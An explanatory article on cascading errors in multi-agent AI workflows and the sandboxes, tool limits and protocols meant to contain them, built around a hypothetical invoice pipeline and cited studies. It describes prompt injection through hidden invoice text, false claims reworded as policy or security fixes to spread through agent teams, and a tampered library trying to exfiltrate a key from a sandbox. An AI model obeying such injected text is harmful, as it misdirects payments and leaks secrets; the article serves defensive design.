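# Safeguards for multi-step AI agents: sandboxes, tool-use limits and common protocols against cascading errors

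## What are multi-step AI agents, and what is a cascading error?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works towards a goal over many steps and acts on other software as it goes. It may search a company's files, write and run code, update a database or send a payment. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that there is no agreed definition and lists common features instead: some independent planning, decision-making and action, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. For tracing errors, it is more useful to define an agent narrowly, as a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and continuing until the task ends.

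A workflow is a set of connected steps, carried out by one or more agents, in which later steps use earlier results. A cascading error is one that causes further errors in the steps, agents or systems that depend on it. In IMDA's supply-chain example, a model invents an inventory figure, and later steps order far too much stock or too little.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It cannot open a file or move money. Ordinary software around the model, known as the harness, does those things on its behalf. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer, and the basic cycle is the same in other agents:

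1. The harness assembles a prompt, which contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, some facts about the computer it is running on, and the user's request.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to run a function, command or service.
3. If the model has returned a tool call, the harness runs it.
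4. The harness adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. Control then goes back to the user.

Suppose a user asks for a diagram to be added to a project's documentation. The model first requests a command that prints the existing file. The harness runs the command and adds the file's text to the prompt, which gives the model what it needs to request an edit. According to Bolin, one user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

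In Codex, each new prompt begins with the old one, word for word, partly because this lets the model's provider reuse earlier computation. A wrong result from the third step is therefore still in the prompt at the fortieth, where it can affect the model's next action. The prompt cannot keep growing forever, because every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text that it can use at once. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues. Bolin presents this as housekeeping, but it plausibly also matters for errors, because a condensed history could keep a wrong figure and lose the document that would have exposed it.

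The final message is also only part of what an agent produces. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has written or changed on the user's machine. The agent has already made these changes by the time the user reads a message such as "I added the file you asked for".

### Several agents and one invoice

Developers often divide a task among several agents. IMDA describes three simple arrangements. In a sequential set-up, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. In a supervisor set-up, one agent calls specialised agents much as it would call a tool. In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand over to one another when needed. Besides speed, dividing the work has a safety benefit, because each agent can have its own narrow set of tools and permissions, whereas a single agent would need all the tools and permissions for the whole task.

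An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a task among other agents and gathers their results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, gives the example of a lead agent that splits a literature review into parts for subagents to research in parallel. According to the same passage, errors can spread between agents, and agents with the same underlying model or the same tools may fail in the same way. A second agent is therefore a weaker safeguard than a second person would be, at least if both agents run on the same model and that model tends to misread a certain kind of document.

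In a hypothetical example, a company uses four agents in sequence to handle supplier invoices. The *reader* records the supplier, invoice number, bank account and amount from each invoice. The *checker* compares this record with the company's files. The *payer* instructs the bank to pay. The *notifier* emails the supplier to say the money is on its way.

A supplier sends an invoice for 1,250.00 euros. The reader drops the comma and the decimal point and records the amount as 125000. The checker correctly confirms that the supplier is on the company's list, that the bank account matches and that nobody has already paid this invoice number, so it approves the record. It does not open the original invoice, because extracting the amount was the reader's job. The payer transfers 125,000 euros, which is 123,750 euros too much. The notifier then writes to the supplier to confirm a payment of 125,000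 euros.

Only the reader agent made a mistake in the ordinary sense. The other three agents followed their instructions using the information they had, and testing each of them alone on correct records would have revealed no errors.

### What can spread

In the invoice case, the first thing to spread is a false statement. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines this spread in terms of a single minimal claim that is wrong by the standard of the task, here "the amount is 125,000 euros". A later agent adopts the claim if its output states or implies it, or if its conclusion or action would no longer hold once the claim was removed or negated. The second condition matters most because the checker's output may be the single word "approved", which depends entirely on the wrong figure. Someone searching the messages for "125,000" would miss it.

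Xie and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of error. A factuality error contradicts the facts against which the task is judged. A faithfulness error contradicts, or is not supported by, the evidence the agent had, including messages from earlier agents. The reader's figure is both, because the reader had the invoice. If the checker received only the record, its approval is faithful to its evidence but rests on a false figure. A test of whether each agent sticks to its sources would therefore catch the reader's error but pass every later agent.

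Some designs pass on more than a short record. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models a chain where each agent receives the original prompt and all earlier outputs. This gives later agents more to check against, but also more places to pick up an old error. In either case, an agent does not automatically adopt an error it receives. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, stress that the agent may amplify, weaken or correct the error, and that scoring only the final answer does not show which of these happened. How often each occurs has to be measured, and there is some mathematics for it.

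Unlike the false record, the payment is a wrong action with lasting effects. While the figure exists only in the record, it is easy to correct. Once the bank has moved the money, correcting the record does not bring it back, and the company has to ask the supplier for a refund. The email is even harder to undo, because a second message can apologise for the first but cannot unsend it. IMDA treats reversibility as a separate risk factor. An agent that books a meeting on the wrong day can easily move it, but one that writes to people outside the organisation or enters into a contract can create obligations that remain after the error is corrected.

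Most of what agents do today seems to be harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents, all through Anthropic's own coding agent and developer interface. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a news summary of the study, reports that most actions were low-risk and reversible, and that only a tiny fraction had irreversible consequences, such as messages sent to outside recipients. This is reassuring about the average action, but less so about a workflow like the invoice one, which is meant to end in a payment and an email.

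Overload can spread without any false statement. Suppose the payer sends a correct instruction and the bank's system is slow to confirm. The harness reports a timeout, and the model requests the payment again. If the bank treats each request as new, the company pays twice. Even if the bank recognizes the duplicates, repeated requests for a few hundred invoices can slow its system further, which causes more timeouts and more requests. IMDA lists the disruption of connected systems by too many requests among the risks of agents. Runaway interaction between automated systems is older than language models. Trading algorithms reacting to one another contributed to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010.

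These problems call for different remedies. Comparing the record with the invoice would stop the false figure but not the repeated requests, while a cap on repeated requests would not prevent a single wrong transfer.

### Mistakes and attacks on the same path

The reader's error was an accident, but a dishonest supplier could as easily have caused it on purpose with a prompt injection. This is text in a document, web page or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, an invoice might contain a line, in white letters on a white background, telling any automated system to record the amount as 125,000 euros. A person would not see this line, but the reader receives it with the rest of the text. If the reader complies, it produces the same record as before, and the checker and the payer cannot tell from that record whether the cause was an accident or an attack.

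OWASP, an organisation best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, included cascading failure in its 2026 list of the ten main security risks of agents, which it drew up with more than 100 contributors. According to *Cascading Failures*, a lesson from the software-security company Snyk, the initial fault might be an invented decision, a malicious prompt, a corrupted memory or a bad response from a tool. Whatever its origin, the fault becomes a cascading failure when it spreads.

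Attacks can be more dangerous than accidents. Accidental errors occur wherever the model is weak, while an attacker can look for the place where an error will do the most harm. Xie and colleagues show in experiments that an adversary can use the structure of a network of agents to choose where to plant a false claim. Attackers can also inject instructions that no misreading would produce, such as one to change a bank account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these injection attacks particularly difficult to defend against, because they arrive in content that neither the user nor the developer controls. A safeguard that contains nearly all accidental errors may therefore do much worse against deliberate attacks.

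### Why an agent's error is harder to interrupt

Suppose the company had used a chatbot instead. A clerk uploads the invoice and asks for the amount, and the same model makes the same error, answering "125,000 euros". But the error has no effect unless the clerk makes the payment, and the clerk has a fair chance of noticing that a small order has become a very large bill.

In the four-agent workflow, no one has a chance to intervene unless someone builds one in. The core argument in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is that because agents act directly on other systems, people have fewer chances to intervene before a failure causes harm. IMDA adds that agents may act faster than any oversight can detect and stop them. It also doubts that having a person approve every step works at scale, because people who face constant requests tire of the alerts and begin to trust the machine's suggestions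 by default.

Anthropic found that its coding agent was working for longer without human involvement. According to Digital Watch, however, users who gave the agent more freedom also interrupted it more often when something looked unusual, and on complex tasks the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people stopped it. Longer runs therefore do not necessarily mean that nobody is watching. But users need a visible sign of trouble to know when to interrupt, and the invoice workflow gives none until the money has gone.

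However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that AI systems have generally become more reliable, and it describes the evidence on failures between agents in real deployments as limited. The argument concerns what happens after an error and gives little indication of how often errors occur. A workflow with rarer errors but no one in a position to catch them could turn out better or worse than the one it replaces.

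### Three stages and three kinds of control

The opportunities to catch an error differ across three stages of a system's life. During *development*, people design and build the agents and their workflow. This stage includes any training in simulated environments, where a model might practise on made-up invoices with a pretend bank. During *testing*, people run the finished system, or parts of it, to find out how it fails before anyone relies on it. *Deployment* begins when the system does real work, with real suppliers and real money, and lasts as long as the system runs. A mistaken payment of 125,000 euros to a pretend bank loses no real money, but if training rewards the mistake, the model may make it more often later.

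Three kinds of technical control recur at all of these stages. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks, secrets and machine resources an agent can reach. Tool-use limits restrict what the agent may do with what it can reach, for instance by letting it read a database but not change it. Communication protocols fix the format of what an agent sends and receives, so that a message between agents arrives as named fields instead of free text. The distinction between sandboxes and tool-use limits resembles one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* between access (the channels through which a system can affect the world) and permissions (its authority to take particular actions).

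In their simplest form, none of these would have stopped the invoice error. The payer needs access to the bank to do its job. It has permission to pay approved invoices, and this one was approved. The amount field only requires a number, so 125000 is valid.

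## How does one error spread through a workflow?

### Errors that accumulate step by step

The simplest estimate assumes that every step in a workflow must succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p and steps fail independently, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. Four invoice agents that are each right 99% of the time would handle about 96% of invoices correctly. Coding agents can make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, and at 99% per step, the chance of getting through 100 steps without an error is about 37%. To finish a 100-step task correctly 95% of the time, an agent would need to get about 99.95% of its steps right, which allows roughly one error in 2,000 steps.

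Even an imperfect check makes a correct run much more likely. Suppose a check after every step catches 90% of errors, and the agent repairs every error caught. The rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% per step to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. However, a check that wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps would interrupt about 63% of 100-step runs at least once.

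The formula makes the strong assumption that errors are independent. If they aren't, its estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose the model makes no mistakes on 99% of invoices and fails at every step on the remaining 1%, because their layout confuses it. Averaged over all invoices, each step still fails 1% of the time, but a 100-step workflow succeeds on 99% of invoices instead of 37%, because the errors all fall on the same few invoices. The formula greatly underestimates the success rate in this case. It also overestimates how many errors a check will catch if the check runs on the same model and misreads the same layouts.

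The formula pⁿ also doesn't account for what happens after the first error. A run with one wrong record counts as a failure, just like a run with a wrong record, a wrong approval, a wrong payment and a wrong email. So does a run in which a later agent notices the mistake and corrects it. The formula therefore estimates how often an error occurs, but not how far it spreads, which depends on which agents read one another's output and how readily they accept it.

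### A model of how agents adopt a false claim

Xie and colleagues treat a false claim much as an epidemiologist treats an infection. They follow one claim through successive rounds of messages, and write sᵢ(t) for the probability that agent i holds the claim at round t. What happens next depends on three quantities:

- The *connection matrix* A records who reads whom. Its entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if the output of agent j goes into the prompt of agent i, and 0 if it does not.
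- The *transmission rate* β is the probability that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round.
- The *recovery rate* δ is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round. It lumps together forgetting, self-correction and outside checks.

The derivation has four steps:

1. Agent j passes the claim to agent i only if i reads j, j holds the claim and the transmission succeeds. The probability of this is β·aᵢⱼ·sⱼ(t), so the attempt fails with probability 1 − β·aᵢⱼ·sⱼ(t).
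2. If the attempts are independent, the probability that they all fail is the product of these terms. At least one succeeds with probability fᵢ(t) = 1 − Πⱼ(1 − β·aᵢⱼ·sⱼ(t)).
3. In the next round, agent i holds the claim if it already held it and did not drop it, or if it did not hold it and has just picked it up. This gives sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·fᵢ(t).
4. While all the probabilities are small, products of two of them are negligible, and fᵢ(t) is roughly β times the sum of the probabilities of the agents that i reads. The whole system then becomes s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]·s(t), where s(t) is the list of all the agents' probabilities and I is the identity matrix, which leaves such a list unchanged.

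When the list is multiplied by the same matrix every round, it eventually grows or shrinks by a constant factor per round, which here is 1 − δ + β·ρ(A). The term ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Loosely, it is the number of agents that a typical agent reads, with extra weight on the well-connected ones. The claim spreads when the factor is greater than 1, that is, when β·ρ(A) > δ.

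As an illustration, take β = 0.2 and δ = 0.3:

| Arrangement | Spectral radius ρ(A) | β·ρ(A) | Change per round while the claim is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents that read each other | 1 | 0.20 | Falls by 10% |
| A hub and three workers, with messages in both directions | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 0.35 | Rises by about 5% |
| Four agents that all read one another (a full mesh) | 3 | 0.60 | Rises by 30% |
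| Four agents in a one-way chain | 0 | 0 | Falls by 30% |

The rates are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from who reads whom. When two agents read each other's output, the error shrinks. In the star, it grows by only 5% per round, so it takes about 15 rounds to double, and many workflows end before then. In the full mesh, it doubles in under three rounds. The gap widens as agents are added, because the radius for n agents is n − 1 in a mesh but only √(n − 1) in a star. With ten agents, those radii are 9 and 3.

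### Why the criterion misses one-way chains

The last row, which describes the invoice workflow, is misleading. In a one-way chain, every eigenvalue of A is zero, so the criterion β·ρ(A) > δ cannot hold at any transmission rate. Taken literally, this would mean that an error in a chain always dies out.

The criterion describes the long run, in which a claim repeatedly returns to agents that have already received it. In the invoice workflow, nothing returns to the reader agent. A false amount only has to pass each hand-over once, and the payment goes out well before the long run begins. The chance that a claim survives k hand-overs in a single pass is βᵏ. A claim gets from the reader to the notifier less than 1% of the time with β = 0.2 and 78% of the time with β = 0.92, but the criterion gives the same result in both cases.

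Xie and colleagues found the 0.92 in their own chain of five agents, where an average of 92% of the agents carried the tracked text after five rounds. Each agent reads only the one before it, so the chain's spectral radius is indeed 0. The spectral radius is therefore the wrong measure for a pipeline, where the transmission rate at each hand-over matters instead. In the invoice workflow, that rate is probably close to 1 for the payer, which has no other source for the amount.

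### How high are the transmission and recovery rates?

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave one agent a random codeword and counted another agent as infected once its output contained the codeword. They ran 20 trials for each arrangement. The best-fitting transmission rate was 0.37 in the mesh, 0.67 in the star and 0.92 in the chain. The recovery rate was between 0 and 0.025. Fits to logs from their attack experiments gave similarly low recovery rates, at most 0.10 in any setting.

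The table's recovery rate of 0.3 is therefore generous. With the fitted mesh values of 0.37 and 0.025, even two agents that read each other are far above the threshold. At these values, almost any arrangement with a loop amplifies the claim, so the criterion hardly separates safe arrangements from risky ones.

Recovery may be more common than these tests suggest. A meaningless codeword makes no claim, so an agent has no grounds for rejecting it. The attack messages did contain false claims, but Xie and colleagues wrote most of them to be persuasive. Neither test shows how often an agent drops an honest mistake that it can check. The good fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the codeword curves cover only five rounds and the model has two adjustable constants. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

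*Hallucination Cascade* reports a more encouraging result. It tested chains of up to three agents, with each agent revising the work of those before it. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, while factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because the score combines a language model's judgment with a measure of how closely each claim resembles a list of reference facts. It is not the share of claims that are false, and even a claim that matches a reference fact exactly can score above zero. A later agent could lower the score by leaving out unusual claims without correcting anything, which would be consistent with the slight loss of accuracy. The result suggests that longer chains don't always make errors worse, but 0.272 divided by 0.422 is not a recovery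 rate.

### Six frameworks and one outdated notice

Xie and colleagues also tested six frameworks, which are software packages for building teams of agents. LangChain and MetaGPT ran as chains, LangGraph and CrewAI as stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL as meshes, each with three or four agents. The planted error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. Xie and colleagues wrote it into the first agent's standing instructions and then recorded which agents repeated or relied on it. They did not count agents that mentioned the notice only to reject it.

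In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% had. How fast the notice spread depended on how the agents were connected. It moved down chains one agent at a time, reached all the workers in a star at once after the hub had it, and reached every agent in a mesh within three steps.

Some of these teams had a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent, but it made no difference to the outcome, even in AutoGen, where the reviewer could read the entire conversation. A reviewer that reads only what the other agents have written sees that they all agree about the data source and sees nothing that contradicts them. The checker in the invoice workflow has the same problem with the amount.

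However, the method makes the first agent very likely to accept the notice, because agents normally follow their standing instructions. The experiment therefore shows how far a claim spreads once an agent has accepted it, but little about how often agents accept one. In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues sent false claims as ordinary messages and checked whether the team's final product contained them. In most settings, plainly stated claims almost never reached the final product. The clear exception was MetaGPT on multi-step mathematics problems, where the claims had a success rate of 46.7%.

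The results changed when Xie and colleagues reworded the same claims as company policy or as an urgent security fix. In five frameworks, the reworded claims reached the final product in 77% to 100% of runs, depending on the task and the wording. In CrewAI, they did so in 32% to 52% of runs. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a star layout, so which agents read each other's messages does not by itself explain the difference. How a framework words and routes those messages also has a large effect.

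It is unclear which of these experiments an accidental error most resembles, but the reader's figure of 125,000 euros seems closer to the outdated notice, which spread almost everywhere, than to the plain messages, which mostly failed. An agent can weigh a plain false statement in a message against whatever else it knows about the question. But the payer has never seen the invoice, so it has nothing to weigh the figure against, and the figure arrives in the expected field of an ordinary record.

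The timing of a correction matters too, although the evidence for this is thinner. Xie and colleagues argue that errors become harder to correct as a workflow goes on, because later work builds on the error and conflicts with the correction. They counted the polluted rounds that had accumulated by the time they intervened, and found 1.0 at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This count would rise with time even if every correction succeeded immediately, so it shows that late corrections have more to clean up, but not that they fail more often. The argument is still plausible, since a later correction in the invoice workflow would have to deal with a payment as well as a record.

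### Does a central agent filter errors or broadcast them?

In the star-shaped frameworks, the error spread much more when it started at the hub than when it started at a worker. When Xie and colleagues planted the notice with the hub, the infection rate was 100% in both LangGraph and CrewAI. With a worker, it was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The direction of the effect is clear, but they do not explain exactly what the worker percentages count. One affected agent out of four would be 25%, so either the worker that received the notice often did not count as infected, or the figure measures something other than the final share of infected agents.

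This suggests that a central agent is a serious weak point. A widely quoted result seems to suggest the reverse. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five architectures:

- a single agent;
- *independent* agents, which work in parallel without reading one another, while an aggregator joins their results together;
- a *centralised* team with an orchestrator;
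- a *decentralised* team, whose agents debate with one another;
- a *hybrid* team, which has an orchestrator and also some direct contact between workers.

They ran these architectures with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. All 260 configurations had matched prompts, tools and computing budgets. Independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for agents under a central orchestrator.

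Kim and colleagues define this factor as the extra computational work that results from coordination failures, not as a count of wrong answers. They estimate it from the volume of text in the execution traces, which are the logs of what the agents did. The 17-fold increase in the independent-agent architecture could not have come from a false claim spreading between agents, because none of them read another's output.

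For wrong answers there is a separate measure, the team's task error rate divided by that of a single agent. Kim and colleagues put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates that they report imply slightly lower values, which the third column below works out:

| Architecture | Tasks completed | Task error rate relative to a single agent | "Error amplification" in the traces | Average number of turns |
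|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

Independent agents failed about a fifth more often than a single agent, not 17 times as often. The other three architectures were about as reliable as a single agent on average, but results varied widely between tasks. Centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and 50.3% lower on Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before.

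Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression, a statistical model that predicts the success rate from properties of the model, the task and the team. The amplification factor had no significant effect (p = 0.658), and neither did its combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332). Its combination with how well a single agent does on the task was significant (p = 0.022), but only before correcting for testing 19 coefficients at once. The 17.2 and the 4.4 are therefore poor evidence about how often a workflow ends in a wrong result. Amplification could still be harmful, because the regression can barely separate its effect from those of the other coordination measures. Each architecture has a single fixed value for each of these measures, including the amplification factor, across all six sets of tasks.

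The numbers of turns also allow a rough test of the compounding formula. A single agent completed 46.6% of tasks in an average of 7.2 turns, which would correspond to a success rate of about 90% per turn. At that rate, a centralised team averaging 27.7 turns would complete only about 5% of tasks, but it completed 46.3%. Many of the extra turns were presumably messages, checks or parallel work rather than additional steps that all had to succeed. Compounding a per-step error rate over every turn in a log can therefore greatly overstate the risk of failure.

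Kim and colleagues found some evidence that a hub can contain errors. In the centralised and hybrid teams, the orchestrator cross-checked the workers' reasoning before combining it, and in the decentralised teams the agents challenged one another. On average, these teams made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. Centralised teams left out necessary context at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for the baseline. Their rate of numerical errors, such as mistakes in rounding or converting units, fell much less, to 18.3% from a baseline of 20.9% to 24.1%. In hybrid teams, numerical errors rose to 26.4%. A hub may therefore be less help in the invoice case, where the error is a number.

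These results are consistent once we account for where the error starts. In the centralised teams of Kim and colleagues, the workers did most of the work, so most errors presumably began with them, and the hub had a chance to catch those errors before it combined the results. The low infection rates that Xie and colleagues measured for errors planted with a worker fit this explanation. When the error is in the hub, there is no such checkpoint, and the workers receive the error as part of their assignment with little reason to check it.

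The adoption model can represent this if each direction has its own rate, which Xie and colleagues do not try. Let u be the adoption rate from worker to hub and d the rate from hub to worker. For a hub with three workers, the quantity to compare with the recovery rate δ is √(3ud). With both rates at 0.2, this is 0.35, as in the table of arrangements, just above a recovery rate of 0.3. If the hub becomes stricter with its workers and u falls to 0.05, the result is 0.17, and the error dies out. But an error that begins in the hub still reaches each worker with probability d in the next round, however strict the hub is with them.

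If the model used a single rate for both directions, it would also give an error at the hub only about 1.7 times the early weight of an error at a worker. Xie and colleagues measured gaps of 6.3-fold and 10.3-fold, so the hubs in these frameworks probably already passed on errors at a much higher rate than they accepted them.

A strong orchestrator does not fully make up for weak workers. Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in centralised teams on a web-research task. In all three model families, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. This was a single set of tasks, but it suggests that many worker errors get past the orchestrator.

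### When every agent receives the same faulty input

An error at the hub is dangerous because it reaches all the workers at once. An error in a document that they all read can do the same, even if no agent has made a mistake. Yu and colleagues compared input errors that reached every agent reading the shared input with errors that reached only one agent. They used questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from several Wikipedia articles, and made small changes to the input, such as a different name, date or quantity. They tested six workflows, including a sequence, a vote, a debate and a mesh, with three models from the Qwen family.

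Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents received the faulty input, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one did. The shared error reduced accuracy more in every combination of model and workflow. The loss also depended on the workflow. With the model Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy dropped from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with a feedback loop.

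The largest of the three models had the highest accuracy on clean inputs in every workflow, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was faulty. Part of that drop comes from its higher starting accuracy, which left it more correct answers to lose.

Yu and colleagues found that a single faulty input reduced the accuracy of the final answer only slightly, while Xie and colleagues found that entire teams adopted a claim from one planted notice. The studies measured different things, but a more important difference is probably what the other agents could see. When Yu and colleagues altered one agent's input, the rest of the team could still work from the correct version. In the experiments with the planted notice, which was outdated, no agent appears to have had evidence against it. If this explanation is right, the number of agents matters less than whether some of them have their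 own access to the original evidence. In the invoice workflow, only the reader has that access. A second reader would help if it opened the invoice itself, but not if both readers worked from the same faulty text extraction.

Yu and colleagues also built a model of their own, called REPA, which avoids the trouble with one-way chains. Instead of looking for a long-run growth rate, it follows the error along each path through the workflow:

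1. Run the same question twice, once with the original input and once with the altered one.
2. For each agent, measure how much its input changed and how much its output changed as a result. From many such pairs, estimate how strongly that agent passes on a change.
3. Multiply these strengths along each path from the source of the error to the final answer, and add up the paths.

If three agents in a row each pass on 90% of a change, about 73% of it reaches the end (0.9³). If there are two routes to the final agent, their contributions are added together. REPA can handle loops because it treats each repeated use of an agent as a new step, so every path ends. The full version uses matrices because it tracks four kinds of error at once, and one kind can turn into another.

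REPA was good at ranking situations by how strongly an error would affect the final output. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the outcome directly from the source. It was only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 to 0.26. The measurements came from a language model, and in the prediction tests its instructions included information about the planted error and a request not to use it as evidence. This could have influenced the scores.

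The same approach can help find where an error began. The agent whose output looks most abnormal is often not the one at fault. In the invoice workflow, the most alarming event is a payment of 125,000 euros, but the payer did its job correctly. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent and then tried to identify it from the changes in the others. Picking the agent with the largest change identified the disabled agent 43% of the time. Subtracting the part of each change that an agent had inherited from earlier agents raised this to 77% and cut the rate of false accusations from 23% to 5%. However, the disabled agent produced an obvious placeholder instead of an answer, and a plausible wrong number would probably be harder to trace.

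## What does a sandbox contain, and how is it built?

Agents can spread errors without exchanging messages. One agent may delete a file that another program needs, or send a password to the wrong server. A sandbox is meant to limit this kind of damage.

Without a sandbox, a coding agent can usually do whatever the person who started it can do. Wiesen describes OpenAI's basic sandboxing mechanism in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. The operating system starts each of the agent's commands with reduced permissions, and any programs those commands start inherit the same limits.

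An alternative to sandboxing is to ask the user before each risky action, as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally did. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of the requests, and within weeks they developed the alert fatigue that IMDA warns of. A sandbox doesn't depend on anyone paying attention, at least while the agent stays inside it.

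### What the agent shares with the computer

To open a file, start another program or connect to a network, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Isolation techniques differ mainly in which kernel handles these requests.

The lightest sandboxes use the kernel of the host (the computer they run on) and add rules to it. On Linux, Landlock restricts which folders a program can read or change and which network ports it can connect to, while seccomp blocks whole types of system call. Seatbelt does a similar job on macOS. Another Linux tool, bubblewrap, gives a program its own restricted view of the computer's files and network. Most developer tools still work under such rules, but according to Anthropic's documentation, Docker is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox and most database drivers cannot connect from inside it.

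A container adds a private set of files, loaded from a prepared image, but it still uses the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all of them. gVisor reduces this risk by placing a substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. A small virtual machine, or microVM, goes further and runs its own complete kernel on simulated hardware. To reach the host, an agent's code would have to break out of the software that runs the virtual machine. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) notes that Amazon's cloud services use one such system, Firecracker, to run untrusted code.

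*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) compares start-up times for these techniques. Wang and Zheng built the fastest tool in the comparison, also called Sandlock, so their figures are best read as rough guides.

| Technique | Kernel | Start-up time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock and seccomp, combined in Sandlock | Host's | About 6 ms | A kernel bug can expose the host, and Sandlock needs a recent version of Linux |
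| bubblewrap or Firejail | Host's | About 30 ms | A kernel bug can expose the host, and neither tool can limit access to particular websites |
| Docker container, without administrator rights | Host's | About 300 ms | A kernel bug can expose the host, and someone has to prepare and maintain an image |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel in software | About 200 ms | Slower file access, and problems with some build tools |
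| Firecracker microVM | Its own | About 100 ms | Needs hardware support and an image |

If every command started in a fresh sandbox, 300 commands would add about 90 seconds with Docker and under 2 seconds with Sandlock. An operator can avoid most of this delay by keeping one container running for a whole session, so that it starts only once. Model responses also take time. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare, gives 0.5 to 3 seconds as the typical response time. In that system, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made reading files in sequence 20% to 40% slower, but neither noticeably delayed the agents. The slower file reads would probably affect a coding agent that compiles large programs more.

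The techniques can't simply be ranked by strength. Prasakis accepts that containers isolate less well than microVMs, but argues that how a microVM compares with Seatbelt depends on the attack.

Anthropic chose the sandbox for each product partly based on who would be supervising the agent. Claude Code uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap because its typical user is a developer who can judge a command. Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, uses a full virtual machine because its typical user can't. Besides being slower, the virtual machine caused two other problems. Any failure during its start-up made Cowork unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's own loop out of the virtual machine and kept only the code that the agent executes in it. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

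### One command, from the agent to the operating system

Suppose the reader agent in the invoice workflow wants to run a script that turns a PDF invoice into text. The script relies on a free software library, and someone has tampered with the library. Under Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, as Anthropic documents it, the command would go as follows:

1. The harness compares the text of the command with its permission rules before anything runs. The command looks harmless, so it passes.
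2. The harness starts the script inside the sandbox. The library, and any program that the library starts, runs under the same limits.
3. The script reads the invoice and saves the text in the working folder. The kernel allows both.
4. The library tries to add a line to a file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. That file is outside the working folder, so the kernel refuses.
5. The library tries to read the private key with which the user logs in to other computers. By default this succeeds, because sandboxed commands can read almost the entire computer. Claude Code has no built-in list of secret files, so the user has to name the ones to block.
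6. The library tries to send the key to a server. The command has no direct route to the network and can only contact a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy looks for the server's name on a list of allowed domains and doesn't find it. The user then has to decide, unless a strict setting makes the proxy refuse at once. If the user has switched Claude Code to the mode that skips permission prompts, the connection goes through unless the strict setting is on.

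The key is safe only because the network boundary held after the file boundary failed to protect it. A weak file boundary can also undermine the network boundary, since a command that can write anywhere could alter the system so that a later program gives it network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) therefore says that both kinds of isolation are necessary.

Other tools close the gap in step 5 by default. Hazmat, for example, runs the agent under a separate user account that has no access to the real user's keys. Help Net Security's *Hazmat* describes a demonstration in which one command successfully writes a file into a project but fails to read a private key.

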